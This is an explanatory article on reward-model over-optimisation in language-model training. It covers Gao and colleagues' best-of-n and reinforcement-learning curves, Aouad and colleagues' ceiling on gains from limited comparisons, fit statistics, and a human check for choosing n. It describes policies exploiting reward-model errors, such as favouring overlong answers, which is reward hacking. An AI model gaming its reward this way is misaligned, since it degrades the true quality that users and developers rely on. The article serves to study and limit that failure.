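The constant α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. By this formula, if the true gain peaks at the best of 32 samples, it would fall to zero by the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000.

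Random error alone can't produce the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Then the expected true gain is a fixed share of the gain in score:

true gain = gain in score × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so more optimisation still helps. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as answers become more extreme. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers far too long to be useful.

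One of their examples shows the process on a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a very small reward model chose a sponge. From 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge but the gold model scored below average. Results on single questions are erratic, however. From 30,000 answers, the reward model chose a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

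Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, d(α − β log d), and needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe distance for best-of-n doesn't carry over to it. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence during training, but in these experiments the penalty only had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the settings.

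Collecting fresh labels during training should help more. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each round, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. This assumes that each round's reward model is as good as the single one would have been, which won't be true if the developer splits 2,000 labels into four sets of 500.

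### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more training data reduced over-optimisation, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model of the problem.

In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, which represents how much comparisons made on one prompt help with another. The developer has M comparisons and lets the language model move a KL distance of at most K. Two limits apply to how far above average the chosen response can be.

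The first comes from the distance. The starting model chooses without regard to the true reward, so the rewards of its choices follow the same bell curve. By a standard inequality from information theory, a model within distance K of it satisfies, for every positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This explains why the true reward first grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

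The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The most anyone could do is find the best suitable response among the 2M, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The highest of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws, and a similar argument caps the gain at σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together the two limits give:

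gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

This holds however the developer trains the reward model, including when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling when M and K are large. The developer compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which ranks the whole set, and then chooses the highest-ranked suitable response.

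The table gives the ceiling for the smallest and largest datasets in their experiment, and for the 2,600 training labels in the earlier example of a 3,000-label budget. The last two columns show the distance at which the ceiling stops rising.

| Comparisons | Responses that suit a prompt | Ceiling on the gain | KL limit | Equivalent best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | All | 3.8 standard deviations | 7.1 | 3,300 |
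| 2,600 | All | 4.1 | 8.6 | 14,000 |
| 300,000 | All | 5.2 | 13.3 | 1.6 million |
| 600 | 1% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 35 |
| 2,600 | 1% | 2.8 | 4.0 | 140 |
| 300,000 | 1% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 16,000 |

If every response suits every prompt, so that labels from one prompt are fully useful on all the others, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 37%, which favours small labelling budgets. If only 1% of responses carry over to other prompts, the larger dataset raises the ceiling by 84%, and a reward model trained on 600 comparisons brings no further improvement once it is choosing the best of about 35 responses. Nobody knows what share of responses, p, carries over in a real task.

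These limits are generous, because they assume perfect use of the data. The construction that nearly reaches the ceiling stops gaining at roughly half the KL divergence. For 600 comparisons with every response suitable, that is a KL divergence of 3.5, about the same as choosing the best of 93 answers. Choosing the best of a few dozen answers therefore looks reasonable for a reward model trained on several hundred comparisons. A long reinforcement-learning run doesn't, because Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Past the limit, the formula only rules out further improvement, but Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that the true reward will fall.

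### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law in the experiment described earlier, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. For each trained reward model, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n, then fitted several curves to these peaks. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains:

| Reward model | Labels | √(log M) | log M |
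|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noise-free | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 |

For the smallest model, the data don't show whether the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons or with the square root of that logarithm, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fits slightly better. With noise-free labels, the square-root form beat the plain logarithm by a statistically significant margin for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (R² of 0.989) and the 4-billion-parameter model (R² of 0.972). The experiment rules out a gain proportional to the number of comparisons, which had an R² of only 0.571 on the smallest model. The choice between the two logarithmic curves hardly matters to someone deciding whether to buy more labels.

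The fit supports the shape of the law but not the ceilings in the first table, because each curve had two adjustable constants and would have fitted equally well if the true ceiling were half as high. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the rewards also didn't follow a bell curve. Their distribution had a longer tail for bad answers than for good ones, which probably makes exceptional answers rarer than the theory assumes.

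Aouad and colleagues used no human labels in this experiment, so it leaves out biases that people share, such as a liking for long answers, which optimisation can exploit. They tested best-of-n and, instead of training a chatbot, an idealised version of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to high-scoring answers from a fixed set of 8,192 per prompt. The two methods gave almost the same results, but a chatbot in training can write answers that its starting model would almost never produce.

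They also used the gold model's scores to find the best n for each reward model. A developer has no gold model and has to ask people instead. One way is to take 100 new prompts and have someone compare the reward model's top choice from 16 answers with its top choice from 256, without knowing which is which. If people prefer the choice from 256 in 65 cases, the extra optimisation is still helping. If the split is close to even, the margin of error of about ±10 points is too wide to show which is better, and the cautious choice is to stop at 16. The 100 comparisons can then go into the next reward model's training set, where they are more useful than 100 ordinary pairs because they cover the kind of answers on which the current model is least reliable.
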